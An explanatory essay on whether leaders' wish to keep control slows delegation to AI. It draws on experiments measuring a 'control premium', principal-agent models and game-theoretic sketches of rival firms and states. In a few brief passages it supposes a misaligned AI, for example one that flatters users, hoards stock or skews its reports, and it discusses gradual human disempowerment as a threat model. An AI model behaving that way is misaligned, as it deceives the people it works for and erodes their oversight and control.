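# Does decision-makers' wish to keep control slow delegation to AI?

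## What does it mean to say that leaders will not hand over control?

Delegation to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting a machine make a decision that a human used to make, whether or not a human can still reverse it. Lenders, stock exchanges, delivery firms and air-defence crews have all delegated decisions to machines, some of them decades ago and with far simpler software than today's. As AI systems become more capable, they could take over decisions that now belong to executives, generals and ministers. Some writers on AI expect these decision-makers to hold back because people with power like to keep it, while others expect competition to force them to delegate.

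Both camps use the word "control" for several different things, and a dull example helps to pull them apart. A factory buys bolts. At first its purchasing manager checks the stock, rings two suppliers, settles on a quantity and signs the order. The manager is the decision-maker: the person with the recognised right to decide. (A body such as a board or a regulator can be one too.)

Then the factory installs forecasting software, which drafts each order but sends it only after the manager clicks "approve". Requiring human approval for each action is called keeping a human in the loop. For the first month the manager reads every draft. But the software produces forty a day, nearly all of them fine, and the manager soon starts approving them without reading. This habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it properly is called automation bias. The manager still has formal authority,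 the recognised right to make or reverse the decision, but real authority, meaning effective influence over the outcome, has passed to the software or to whoever configured it.

Later the software sends the orders by itself, while the manager watches a screen and has an hour to stop any of them. The manager is now a human on the loop, and cancelling or replacing an order is an override. Eventually the manager moves to another job, and nobody watches as the software sends orders at night and the supplier's software accepts them. The directors still have formal authority, because they could switch the system off. But doing so might halt the production line, since nobody at the factory remembers which supplier delivers on time.

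Real authority does not always fall with each step. A manager on the loop who studies the screen and overrides one order in twenty may have more authority than a manager in the loop who approves everything.

The control motive is a decision-maker's wish to keep the power to decide, apart from any belief that a human decides better. A factory manager has this motive if they know that software buys bolts better than they do but still want the final say. Competitive pressure is what a decision-maker loses by not delegating when a rival does. If a rival factory automates its buying, holds less stock and charges less, a company that doesn't automate loses money or market share. In similar situations, a state may lose security and a minister may lose office.

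An AI system is misaligned if it pursues an aim that its developers or users did not intend. The software would be misaligned, for example, if it pursued low unit prices so hard that it filled the warehouse with ten years' supply of bolts to get a bulk discount. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence step by step, without any sudden takeover, as institutions across the economy, culture and government replace them with AI.

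### The case that leaders will hold back

The argument that the control motive slows delegation has four premises and a conclusion.

1. People who run companies, armies and states want to keep the power to decide, even where a machine would decide as well or better.
2. They can recognise, in time to act, which delegations would cost them that power.
3. They are able to refuse those delegations, and nobody above or below them can push the change through anyway.
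4. Refusing costs them less than the power is worth to them.
5. Therefore they delegate later, or less, than they would if they cared only about results.

The claim that decision-makers' wish to keep control slows delegation to AI means only that delegation happens later than it would without that wish. This covers both a manager who holds out for six months and a head of state who never hands over control. Someone can accept the claim and still think it hardly matters, so most of the dispute is about how long the delay is.

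Davidson (2025) makes a strong version of the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes on a paper about that hypothesis. He grants that ordinary citizens could lose influence once their labour has no economic value, but doubts that the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would lose it too. He asks why they would compete so fiercely, or drift so far in their values, that they lost power themselves. In his view, they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and they are few enough that they might simply agree to hold back. He finds it hard to picture the process unseating Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the heads of the AI labs.

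This argument assumes that the AI is not misaligned. If it is, Davidson is much more sympathetic to the view that competition will lead leaders to hand over control. In a world of aligned AI, he expects people to do almost none of the work or decision-making. He thinks this would be good, and likens human control of big decisions to putting a ten-year-old in charge. The leaders he describes would happily let AI handle routine purchases, but would keep their office, their property and the ability to change the AI's instructions. So the post gives a reason to expect leaders to stop short of whatever would cost them their position, which is a narrower and more plausible claim than that they will be slow to delegate ordinary decisions. It gives no reason to expect the latter.

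Davidson also tried to argue against his own view, and found the opposing case more convincing than he had expected. In that scenario, people come to prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells them the truth, companies sell them what they prefer, and leaders adopt ideologies according to which nothing of value is being lost. Such leaders may want control as much as anyone, but they don't notice that they are losing it. Davidson still thought such a large cultural change was unlikely.

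Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a similar forecast for different reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect organisations to keep control mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and they expect regulation to reinforce this. They also expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

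Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that these safety records helped to cause the commercial results. They concede that the opposite happened in social media, because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car. The sample is small, and Cruise fell behind partly because regulators revoked its licence. Still, the comparison supports the modest claim that carelessness hurts a company commercially when everyone can see whose machine did the damage. The essay does not discuss military AI, so it has little bearing on what generals will do.

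Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so either approval becomes a formality or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They favor looser forms of control, such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system automatically, and limits on what it can access. For the factory, that might mean a spending cap and a weekly audit, without anyone approving individual actions.

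Researchers disagree about how far such methods will work. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it does not "even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both that claim and their expectation that advanced AI will spread slowly. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), says Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting or persuasion is already failing or soon to fail. That prediction matters here because the commercial case for keeping people involved depends on how well they perform. Once a supervisor's corrections make the results worse, a company has a commercial reason to give the AI more control.

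In this second argument, the firms that Narayanan and Kapoor describe keep control because it is profitable. An owner with no attachment to power would do the same, so the argument does not depend on the control motive.

### The case that competition decides

Davidson was answering *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that decision-makers will come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who give in will displace those who resist. On this account, firms that insist on strict human oversight will lose business to firms that do not.

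This argument is about selection, and it works even if all decision-makers want to keep control. If every factory owner in the country loved being in charge, some might still reluctantly automate their buying and cut their prices. The rest might hold out and, over ten years, close. Nearly all the surviving owners would then have delegated, though none of them wanted to. An observer could not predict this outcome by asking owners how they feel about control.

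In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe the same erosion from inside an institution. Managers give way to machines, they write, "not because anyone consciously aims to surrender authority". AI systems begin with emails and administration, go on to run projects and departments, and end up managing supply chains too complex for any person to follow. Each step saves time or money and looks sensible when someone takes it. Meanwhile, staff lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and the consequences of switching the systems off grow until nobody will accept them. Governments also have to rely on AI, because an army without it would be outmatched.

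If they are right, two of the premises above fail, because refusing does more harm than leaders can accept and the loss of control is never plain enough at any one moment to make them refuse. But the passage only sketches a mechanism and gives no example of an institution that gave up control entirely. It also relies on a comparison with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. That comparison shows dependence but not loss of authority, since a country that cannot do without its grid has not handed it any decisions.

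Kulveit raised a different question in a reply beneath Davidson's post, asking why we should expect formal power to keep turning into real power. The British state does a great deal in the king's name. Its tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs in about the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in the taxes and could spend the money. Today the king has almost no say. Kulveit added that the person nominally in charge of a state or a large corporation is often closer to its servant than its master, which would make Davidson's "dozens of people" less powerful than they look. David Duvenaud, another co-author of the paper, used the same history in an interview with Robert Wiblin, asking how kings who began with absolute power ended up as figureheads.

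Another commenter under the post objected that kings did not drift into being figureheads. Charles I and Louis XVI defied their assemblies and were executed, and James II lost his throne. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining power after seeing what had happened to the others. This is the stronger historical account, and it partly supports both sides. The kings wanted control badly enough to fight for it, as Davidson would predict, but they still lost it. Formal authority then outlasted real authority by centuries. However, the monarchy is not an example of rulers losing power without noticing, which would support the paper's hypothesis more than another figurehead would.

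The two sides' views are closer than they seem, since neither expects a human to keep approving every action. They disagree about whether leaders who refused to hand over control would lose so much that they were removed from power, and whether those leaders would foresee the loss.

### Four reasons that look like the wish for control

A manager may refuse to let software send its own orders for reasons other than a wish to keep control. The refusal is evidence about that wish only if those other reasons can be ruled out, and the way to rule them out is to ask what would make the manager stop refusing.

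The manager may refuse only because the software seems bad at buying bolts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to check that a system does minor tasks well before trusting it with major ones. In their view, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be sent back for redesign. A year's trial in which the software beats the manager should settle this doubt. A manager who accepts the result and still refuses had another reason as well.

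A manager may resist automation to protect a salary rather than to keep control. That manager would accept automation if it came with a guaranteed job or a large enough payoff, while one who wants to make the decisions would not. The two motives are hard to tell apart in practice, because jobs that involve making decisions tend to pay better, and professionals defending their fees usually talk about their judgement.

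Fear of liability is trickier because it often preserves the form of control but not the substance. If a bad order shuts down the production line, somebody has to answer for it. A firm worried about that may have a human sign every order while caring very little who actually chose the quantity. If insurance or the software's supplier covered the losses, the firm would no longer have that worry and would probably drop the signature. Regulation can also change this motive. Narayanan and Kapoor point to steamboats, mining and meatpacking, where companies competed by cutting corners on safety until regulation made them bear costs that had fallen on other people.

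Finally, the law may require a human to decide. We then can't infer the manager's own wishes from what they do until the rule is repealed. But if purchasing managers lobbied for the rule, their wish to keep control (or their salaries) is still helping to prevent delegation, through the law. It is therefore worth finding out who wanted a legal ban on delegation.

People seldom admit that they want to keep control. "The software isn't ready" sounds better than "I like being in charge", and the speaker may sincerely believe it. Decision-makers' stated objections are therefore weak evidence of their motives, and whether they delegate once those objections are resolved is much better evidence. The motive also affects forecasts, because doubts about quality should fade as machines improve, but a wish for control may not.

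### Five questions to put to any case

Most institutions that automate a decision leave a record that mixes these motives with a good deal of self-justification. Five questions help to tell them apart.

1. Who wanted to keep control? The answer should be a person, an office or a profession. "The factory" will not do, because the manager may cling to the orders while the owner would be glad to see the back of them.
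2. What did keeping control cost, and who paid? A manager on a fixed salary can hold out longer than an owner who bears every loss.
3. Who could overrule them? An owner can overrule a manager, and customers can overrule an owner by leaving. Very few people can overrule a head of state.
4. How long did they delay delegation? The clock starts when a machine that could do the job was available. Waiting for software that works is not resistance.
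5. How much real authority remained afterwards? Job titles are a poor guide to this. It is better to know how often the human overrode the machine, whether the override stood, and what it cost the person who made it.

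## How much do people value control for its own sake?

A purchasing manager who still refuses the software after it has won a fair trial is paying for control, or making the factory pay for it. Economists have tried to measure how much people will pay. They offer volunteers a choice between deciding for themselves and letting somebody else decide, and set the payoffs so that letting go often earns more. The control premium is the expected money that a person gives up to keep a decision, leaving aside any belief that they decide better. (Expected money is the average they would earn if they made the same choice many times.)

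### Experiments that put a price on control

The best-known experiment is a card game. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) reports results from the game and several variants, played by 504 people, mostly students in Zurich, who earned about $35 each in a typical session. In every round, a "principal" first chooses whether to keep the right to pick a card or give it to an "agent" for that round. Both players then see 36 cards on a screen. One lies face up and pays each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one is best for the principal, another is best for the agent, and the other 33 pay nothing. Each player pays for "effort", which is the probability of finding out what all the cards are. Whoever holds the right then picks a card, while the other player can only recommend one.

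Each player earns 40 points from their own favourite card. In two versions of the game, the principal also earns 35 points from the agent's favourite, so the principal loses only 5 points if that card is chosen instead of their own. An agent who is in charge also has a reason to search harder. A principal who cares only about money should therefore delegate every time, but principals delegated in only 35.5% of cases in one version and 42.7% in the other. Those who delegated earned on average 30.4% more in the first version, and 44.5% more in the second, than those who kept control.

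These gaps in earnings overstate how much people value control. If both players had chosen their effort as theory predicts, delegating would have raised the principal's earnings by only about 3% in one version and 10% in the other. Much of the remaining gap arose because people in charge paid for too much effort and subordinates paid for too little. Between 30% and 50% of subordinates made no effort.

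Still, misjudging their agents does not fully explain why principals kept control. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how much effort they expected from their agents, and calculated what each principal would have earned by delegating if those expectations were right. Delegation would have paid better in 68% of the cases where principals kept control in the first version, and in 92% in the second. Even with practice, many principals kept control. In a 50-round variant with a bigger reward for delegating, they delegated only 56.5% of the time over the last 25 rounds.

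Principals seem to have disliked being overruled. A principal who delegates may discover where the best card is and then see the agent choose a different one. Discovering this doesn't change her payoff, yet principals who had this experience were less likely to delegate in the next round than those who never learned where the best card was. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people keep control partly to avoid regretting giving it up. If so, a manager who no longer studies the bolt orders will mind the software's choices less than one who still does.

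The card game can't by itself show that people value control for its own sake. Keeping control and delegating are different gambles, and a cautious person might prefer one for its odds. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, accounted for this by having each person price the two gambles separately.

1. The principal chooses a project and the effort she will put into it if she keeps the decision. Effort sets the chance of success, so her choice defines a gamble with known odds and payoffs.
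2. She names the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand the decision over. If the agent's effort reaches that threshold, the agent decides, and otherwise she does. She doesn't know what the agent has chosen, so she gains nothing by naming a false threshold.
3. At her threshold she is indifferent between deciding and delegating. An agent who only just met it would give her another gamble, again with known odds and payoffs.
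4. Later she sees both gambles again, this time with no decision attached, and states the smallest sure sum she would accept in place of each.
5. If she cares only about outcomes, the two sums should be equal. If she asks for more in exchange for the delegation gamble, the right to decide must have been making up the difference.

Suppose she would take 100 points in place of the gamble she faced when in charge, and 117 in place of the one she faced under the agent. She had treated the two gambles as equally good when the first came with the right to decide, so that right was worth 17 points to her. The average gap in the experiment was about 17%. Her attitude to risk cannot explain the gap, because both amounts already reflect it. But the method depends on people naming their true threshold. Someone who demanded a lot from the agent as a bargaining stance, even though it gained them nothing,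 would look like someone who valued control highly.

In both of these games, being in charge also means having power over another player. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) reports an experiment without that power. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Based on their own estimates of the odds, betting on themselves was the more profitable choice 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

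Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) described the design in an earlier working paper of the same name. The experiment had 108 participants, largely students at the University of Delaware, and each bet was for $20. Most participants first estimated how likely they and their partner were to answer each question, without knowing that they would later have to choose which of them to bet on. These estimates made it possible to separate overconfidence from a liking for control. On average, people gave up 3 to 6 percentage points of their chance of winning, worth $0.62 to $1.19. When the two chances were within 10 points of each other, participants bet on themselves far more often than their own estimates justified, but when the chances differed by more than 20 points, they nearly always took the better bet.

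For AI, that pattern matters more than the average. A wish for control that decides only close calls will delay delegation while a machine is slightly better than a person, but not once the machine is much better.

The most recent estimate is lower. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) tested 1,422 people online. They used a series of choices to find two lotteries that each participant liked equally, then asked how much the participant would pay to pick between them instead of letting a stranger pick. Participants had no practical reason to pay, since they liked both lotteries equally, but on average they paid 5.0% of the lottery's expected value. Just over half (53.8%) would pay to choose, 19.1% would pay nothing, and 27.1% would pay to have somebody else choose. Those who wanted to choose gave up 14% on average, and those who wanted somebody else to choose gave up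 9%. A repeat with university students in a laboratory produced similar results.

Korting's *Taking a Load Off* reports higher figures. It studied the question with a view to schemes in which a power company can remotely reduce its customers' electricity use. The average premium for control was 9% to 32% over the practical value of the decision, and it varied with how much was at stake.

### Do people avoid machines, or avoid delegating?

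In the experiments described so far, the alternative to deciding for oneself was usually another person. Research on machines began with the question of why people ignore statistical models that forecast better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched a model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

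The same three researchers found a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only very slightly. Allowing larger adjustments had little further effect. Participants seem to have wanted some control but cared little how much. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* interprets the result as a wish to be an author of the outcome.

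A company selling automation gives up little by letting users make small adjustments. A manager who would refuse software that orders bolts by itself might accept the same software with a button for changing the quantity by 2%. The manager would keep formal authority and a sense of involvement, but the software would determine nearly everything about the order. So even where people strongly want control, that wish may not preserve much real authority.

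This evidence doesn't show whether people were reluctant to delegate to a machine in particular. Testing that requires offering the same people a human delegate as well. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) did so in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, a discussion paper from the German research centre CRC TRR 190, which reports two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants delegated too little to both the human and the AI, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent distrust of algorithms may largely be a reluctance to give up decisions to anyone.

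Other results point the same way. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments in which 5,639 participants handed a real moral decision to an AI more often than to another person. When Freundt and colleagues replaced the human delegate in their lottery experiment with a coin toss, the average premium fell by half. The drop suggests that part of what people resist is another person deciding for them, and a machine may not provoke that resistance. However, a coin is a poor stand-in for a capable AI.

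*Aversion to hiring algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022) is an apparent exception. In its online experiment, workers competing for a job chose a human manager over an algorithm more often than not. But they were choosing who would judge them, not giving up a decision of their own. Job applicants may well object to an algorithm that the manager would be glad to use.

Not everyone is reluctant to delegate. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes a lottery experiment in which most people were happy from the start to let an algorithm choose the option with the highest expected value. Fewer accepted an algorithm that tried to predict what they would have chosen. People may delegate more readily when they can see exactly what rule the algorithm follows, but the experiment did not establish why fewer accepted the second one.

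Most of these studies used simple algorithms or a single decision. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model in a longer negotiation. Its 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, and the chips were worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An Advisor proposed offers that the player could accept or change, a Coach commented on the player's own offers, and a Delegate made the moves itself. All three ran on the same model, which bargained better than people did.

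Participants preferred the Advisor to the Delegate by 44% to 19%. Yet access to the Delegate was the only kind of help that significantly raised a group's total gains. The AI's proposals were better than the humans' in every version, but players with an Advisor or a Coach edited, overrode or ignored them, and drifted back to the kind of trades people make without help.

Players seem to have given up gains to keep control, but it is hard to work out how much. The evidence that delegating made the individual player better off was only suggestive, and some of the benefit went to other players. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the Delegate's offers raised the gains of players who weren't using the AI by 21.6%. A player who preferred the Advisor may therefore have reduced the group's gains by more than their own.

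People asked about their own lives express a similar preference. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents at work and in everyday life. Many were willing to let an agent do most of a task as long as they kept oversight or the final say. They wanted more automation where they trusted the agent or expected to save money, and less where they feared losing a source of fulfilment. The scenarios were hypothetical, so the answers show what people say they prefer when they don't have to give anything up for it.

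### From students to chief executives

None of these experiments recruited company heads, generals or ministers. The participants were mostly students and online volunteers playing for small sums. They had no rival who could put them out of business and no career at stake. It is not obvious which way this biases the results.

People who reach the top of an organisation have probably sought control more than most. Someone in the 27% who would pay to avoid choosing is unlikely to spend thirty years trying to become a general. If leaders come mainly from the group that pays for control, Freundt and colleagues' figure of 14% may describe them better than 5% does. On the other hand, senior people routinely delegate to subordinates and may have lost any reluctance to do so. They may also give up a smaller percentage for control when the stakes are larger, because shareholders will ask about a loss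 of 10% of a company's profits, whereas 10% of a $20 bet is only $2.

Some evidence comes from decisions with larger stakes. People accept lower pay to work for themselves or to do science, and economists often attribute this to a love of autonomy. Freundt and colleagues warn against relying on this explanation, because researchers usually infer it from whatever remains after they have accounted for everything they could measure, and that remainder may reflect errors in those measurements.

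There is even less evidence on managers who delegate to machines. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters working with AI, observes that firms use algorithms to recommend candidates but are often reluctant to let them make hiring decisions alone. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that managers want staff alert enough to override bad advice. That reason concerns the quality of decisions, so it doesn't show that managers value control for its own sake. Field studies of store managers and planners are more relevant, but in those, too, a wish for control is hard to separate from doubts about the software.

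The experiments also measure only how much people value control over a single decision. A chief executive who would pay 10% to choose a supplier might pay far more to remain chief executive, and no laboratory experiment can offer that trade. This research therefore provides little evidence for or against Davidson's claim that heads of state will refuse to give up their positions, but it does bear on the ordinary delegations that come long before.

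For those, a reasonable working figure for the control premium is 10% of what the decision is worth to the decision-maker personally, with 5% as a low case and 15% as a high one. If a factory owner would earn $1 million a year with automated buying, a 10% premium means the owner would keep ordering bolts by hand as long as that cost less than $100,000 a year. Korting's upper estimate is well above 15%, and the coin-toss result suggests that the premium could be smaller when the delegate is a machine.

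## When does competition outweigh the wish for control?

A factory owner who would pay up to $100,000 a year to keep ordering bolts by hand will switch to software when ordering by hand costs more than that. The cost depends on the software and on whether a competitor has already bought it. Economists' standard models of how much a boss delegates to a subordinate leave out competitors and the wish for control, so this section starts with those models and adds both.

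### What a boss gains by letting go

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal (she) and an agent (he) who must pick one project from several that look alike. Her favourite is worth B to her, and his is worth b to him. She receives a fraction α of B if his favourite is chosen, and he receives a fraction β of b if hers is chosen. The closer α and β are to 1, the more their interests agree. Both can put effort into finding out which project is which, and she succeeds with probability E and he with probability e.

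If she keeps formal authority, she picks her favourite when she is informed. When she isn't, she approves whatever he proposes, because a blind guess would be worse. Leaving out the cost of her effort, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If she gives him formal authority, he picks his own favourite when he is informed and otherwise takes her suggestion, so she can expect

eαB + (1 − e)EB.

The difference between the two is eE(1 − α)B, which is never negative. So if nobody's effort changed, she would never gain by giving up the right to decide. The right matters only when both of them know the facts and disagree.

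She may delegate anyway, because he searches harder when she can't overrule him, or because he will accept lower pay if he gets to decide. If only pay matters, she keeps a decision when B(1 − α) > μb(1 − β), where μ is what it costs her to make up each unit of his loss. The decision therefore goes to whoever would lose more from a disagreement, with his loss weighted by μ. When effort matters too, the rule is less simple, but she should certainly keep authority if E ≥ α, meaning that her own chance of finding the best project is at least as high as the fraction of its value that she would get from his choice.

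In Aghion and Tirole's model, an owner delegates formal authority so that a subordinate will search harder or accept lower pay. Software has no salary and searches just as hard when someone might overrule it, so in the model she has no reason to give a machine formal authority. But she can still lose real authority, because she approves whatever the machine proposes whenever she is uninformed. They show that this happens more often when she has too many decisions to make or too little time for each.

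Suppose production waits while a decision-maker checks a machine's proposal. Ignoring interest, she should approve it without checking if α/(1 − α) ≥ hT, where α is the value of the machine's choice as a share of the best one's, T is how long the decision stays useful, and h is the rate at which checking would turn up something better. If the machine's choice is worth 90% of the best one, the left side is 9. If checking takes an hour on average, she should approve without checking any proposal that will be out of date within nine hours.

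The owner might instead let the agent act and reverse its decisions afterwards at a cost, which amounts to being a human on the loop. She will then step in only when a mistake costs more than reversing it. As a factory comes to depend on its software, reversals get more expensive, so overrides should become rarer even if the owner's wish for control stays the same.

Some of the real authority may go to the software vendor. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, compared an AI model before and after the training developers use to instil values such as honesty and harm avoidance. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it. A customer can rewrite the instructions but can't undo the training, so managers may be approving options that the vendor has already narrowed.

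Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, considers a principal who can either ask a better-informed agent for advice or let him decide. She does better to let him decide unless their conflict of interest is too large relative to her own uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme.

An order for bolts can illustrate the trade-off, using the notation in *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004). Let θ be the right number of bolts to order, and suppose the principal's loss from ordering y is (y − θ)². If she delegates to an agent who always orders d bolts too many, her loss is d². If she decides without any advice, the best she can do is order the average of θ, which gives her an expected loss of σ², the variance of θ. Delegating is therefore better than deciding alone if d < σ. For example,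 if θ has a standard deviation of 400 bolts and the agent orders 100 too many, her loss is 10,000 if she delegates and 160,000 on average if she decides alone.

Asking for advice would solve the problem if the advice were honest. But an agent who expects the owner to cut his figure will inflate it, so she learns only roughly what he knows. Dessein's case for delegation rests on that loss of information. If software reports its forecast honestly, the owner can subtract 100 and keep the decision, giving up only her time. A misaligned AI might skew its reports as an ambitious manager would, but then its interests could differ too much from the owner's for delegation to be wise.

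Advice from people also works better than the theory predicts. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which managers could either hear a worker's message or delegate the choice, with or without limits. Managers often kept authority and relied on the messages, and workers almost always told the truth when both sides wanted the same project. Managers who delegated set tighter limits when interests were less aligned, which is close to what Alonso and Matouschek recommend. In their model, complete delegation is never the best policy, and when the conflict is small, the manager should usually approve everything up to a certain size, as a factory does when it gives its software a spending cap.

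Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, put a machine into Aghion and Tirole's model. The principal now has an AI that finds her favourite project with probability E, and she must give the final say either to the AI or to a human employee. The employee works less hard when the AI has it. If e_H is his chance of finding the answer when he has the final say, and e_AI his chance when the AI has it, she should choose the AI if

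(1 − E)/(1 − E/α) ≥ e_H/e_AI,

and always if E ≥ α. Take an employee whose favourite project gives her 80% of what she wants. If the AI succeeds half the time, the left side is 1.33, so he should keep the decision only if having it makes him at least a third more likely to find the answer. If the AI succeeds 70% of the time, the figure is 2.4. At 80%, no amount of diligence is enough.

A mediocre AI with the final say can leave the owner worse off than no AI at all, because the employee stops looking. In a simple version of the model with α = 0.9, this happens when the AI succeeds less than about 89% of the time. The owner then has a sound business reason to keep a person in charge, but from outside that decision would look just like a wish for control.

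In this model, the owner loses no control by choosing the AI, because it picks what she would have picked. The employee does lose control, but his attachment to the decision matters only if it makes him work harder or, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, accept less pay.

### Two rivals

Suppose two factories each earn 100 a year, and each owner would give up as much as v in yearly earnings to keep control. If only one factory delegates its decisions to AI, it undercuts the other and earns 130, while the other earns 70. If both delegate, neither has an advantage and each earns 100 again.

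If her rival keeps control, an owner gets 100 + v by keeping it too and 130 by delegating. If her rival delegates, she gets 70 + v by keeping control and 100 by delegating. Either way she keeps control only if v is more than 30. With v = 15, the high case among the measured premiums, her choices look like this:

| | Rival keeps control | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps control | 115 | 85 |
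| She delegates | 130 | 100 |

Delegating is better in both columns, so both owners delegate and end up with 100 each. If both had kept control, each would have had an outcome worth 115 to her. Both acted sensibly but lost the control they wanted. Their customers may be happy, since any savings from the software have gone into lower prices.

A monopolist with the same taste for control gains only what the software saves her, because she has no rival to take business from. If the software saves her 10 and control is worth 15 to her, she keeps control. She would delegate if a competitor entered her market.

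In the example, an owner gains as much by moving first as she loses by falling behind. In war or in a market with one winner, the loss may be larger than the gain. Suppose the owner who holds out alone earns 50 instead of 70, and v is 40. She then prefers to do whatever her rival does: keeping control is worth 140 against 130 if the rival keeps it, and delegating is worth 100 against 90 if the rival delegates. Both keeping control and both delegating are therefore stable, and which one happens depends on what each owner expects the other to do. For two such owners, good evidence that the other hasn't delegated matters more than a treaty with penalties.

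### Owners who would rather earn less

With the original figures and a v of 40 for both owners, each keeps control by choice, because she gets 140 by keeping it and 130 by delegating. Even if her rival delegated, an owner would still prefer keeping control, for 70 + 40 = 110, to delegating for 100.

Then a new owner who cares only about money buys the rival factory. He delegates and earns 130. The remaining owner earns 70 and considers herself better off than if she had delegated too, because she values being in charge. But if her factory needs 80 a year to survive, it loses 10 a year. With 50 in the bank, it closes after five years, leaving only the factory that delegated.

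An owner who sees bankruptcy coming will probably delegate before the money runs out, since bankruptcy would leave her nothing to control. But if the factory can get by on 60, she can keep earning 70 indefinitely, as a family firm with no debts might. For competition to drive out owners who keep control, at least one rival must not share their wish for it, and lower earnings must be enough to bankrupt a firm.

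A crowded market is likely to have at least one rival who doesn't value control. Just over half of the volunteers Freundt and colleagues tested would pay to make their own choice. If owners resembled those volunteers, there would be only a 29% chance that two randomly chosen rivals both valued control, and almost no chance that twenty all did. Owners probably value control more than the volunteers did, but it takes only one rival who doesn't.

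It is less clear that selection works on states. A country that falls behind seldom disappears, although it may lose a war or its government may lose office. A head of state could therefore refuse to delegate to AI for much longer than a factory owner could, at least in peacetime.

### Could a few leaders agree to hold back?

The obvious remedy for two owners who both prefer 115 to 100 is to agree that neither will delegate. Davidson relies on such an agreement in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* and says it "seems easy" to reach, partly because the leaders would face the same choice repeatedly. In a repeated game, each can punish the other's cheating in later rounds.

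How well this works depends on patience. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit received a year from now. It is close to 1 for a patient leader and lower for one who may be out of office by then. Suppose v = 15 and both owners hold back until one cheats, after which both delegate for ever. Holding back is worth 115 every year. Cheating is worth 130 in the first year and 100 in every year after that. An owner holds back if

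115/(1 − δ) ≥ 130 + 100δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. Most leaders who expect to be around next year should pass that test, so on this point Davidson is right.

But if the victim can't tell cheating from bad luck and takes four years to find out, the cheater earns 130 four times before the punishment starts. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.84. A president who discounts the future by 5% a year and has an 80% chance of surviving each year in office has a δ of 0.76. She would keep the agreement if cheating were detected within a year, but would break it if detection took four years.

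A weaker wish for control also makes the agreement more fragile, because keeping control is all the two sides gain from it. The table shows the lowest discount factor at which restraint holds.

| Value of control (v) | Cheating goes unpunished for one year | Cheating goes unpunished for four years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

Davidson could fairly answer that heads of state stand to lose much more than the satisfaction of placing their own orders. Suppose each leader also loses a position worth 45 a year if both sides delegate. The threshold then falls from 0.5 to 0.2 when cheating lasts one year, and from 0.84 to 0.67 when it lasts four. Leaders who know they will lose office through delegation therefore have a good chance of holding an agreement together, much better than that of leaders who are giving up one supply chain or one targeting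 system at a time, none of which threatens their position.

Repetition helps only if a cheated rival can still retaliate, so the argument fails if a lead is permanent. Suppose the first to delegate earns 130 every year forever because the other can never catch up. Then 130 beats 115 however patient the leader is. Some people expect advanced AI to give whoever gets it first a lead that nobody can close.

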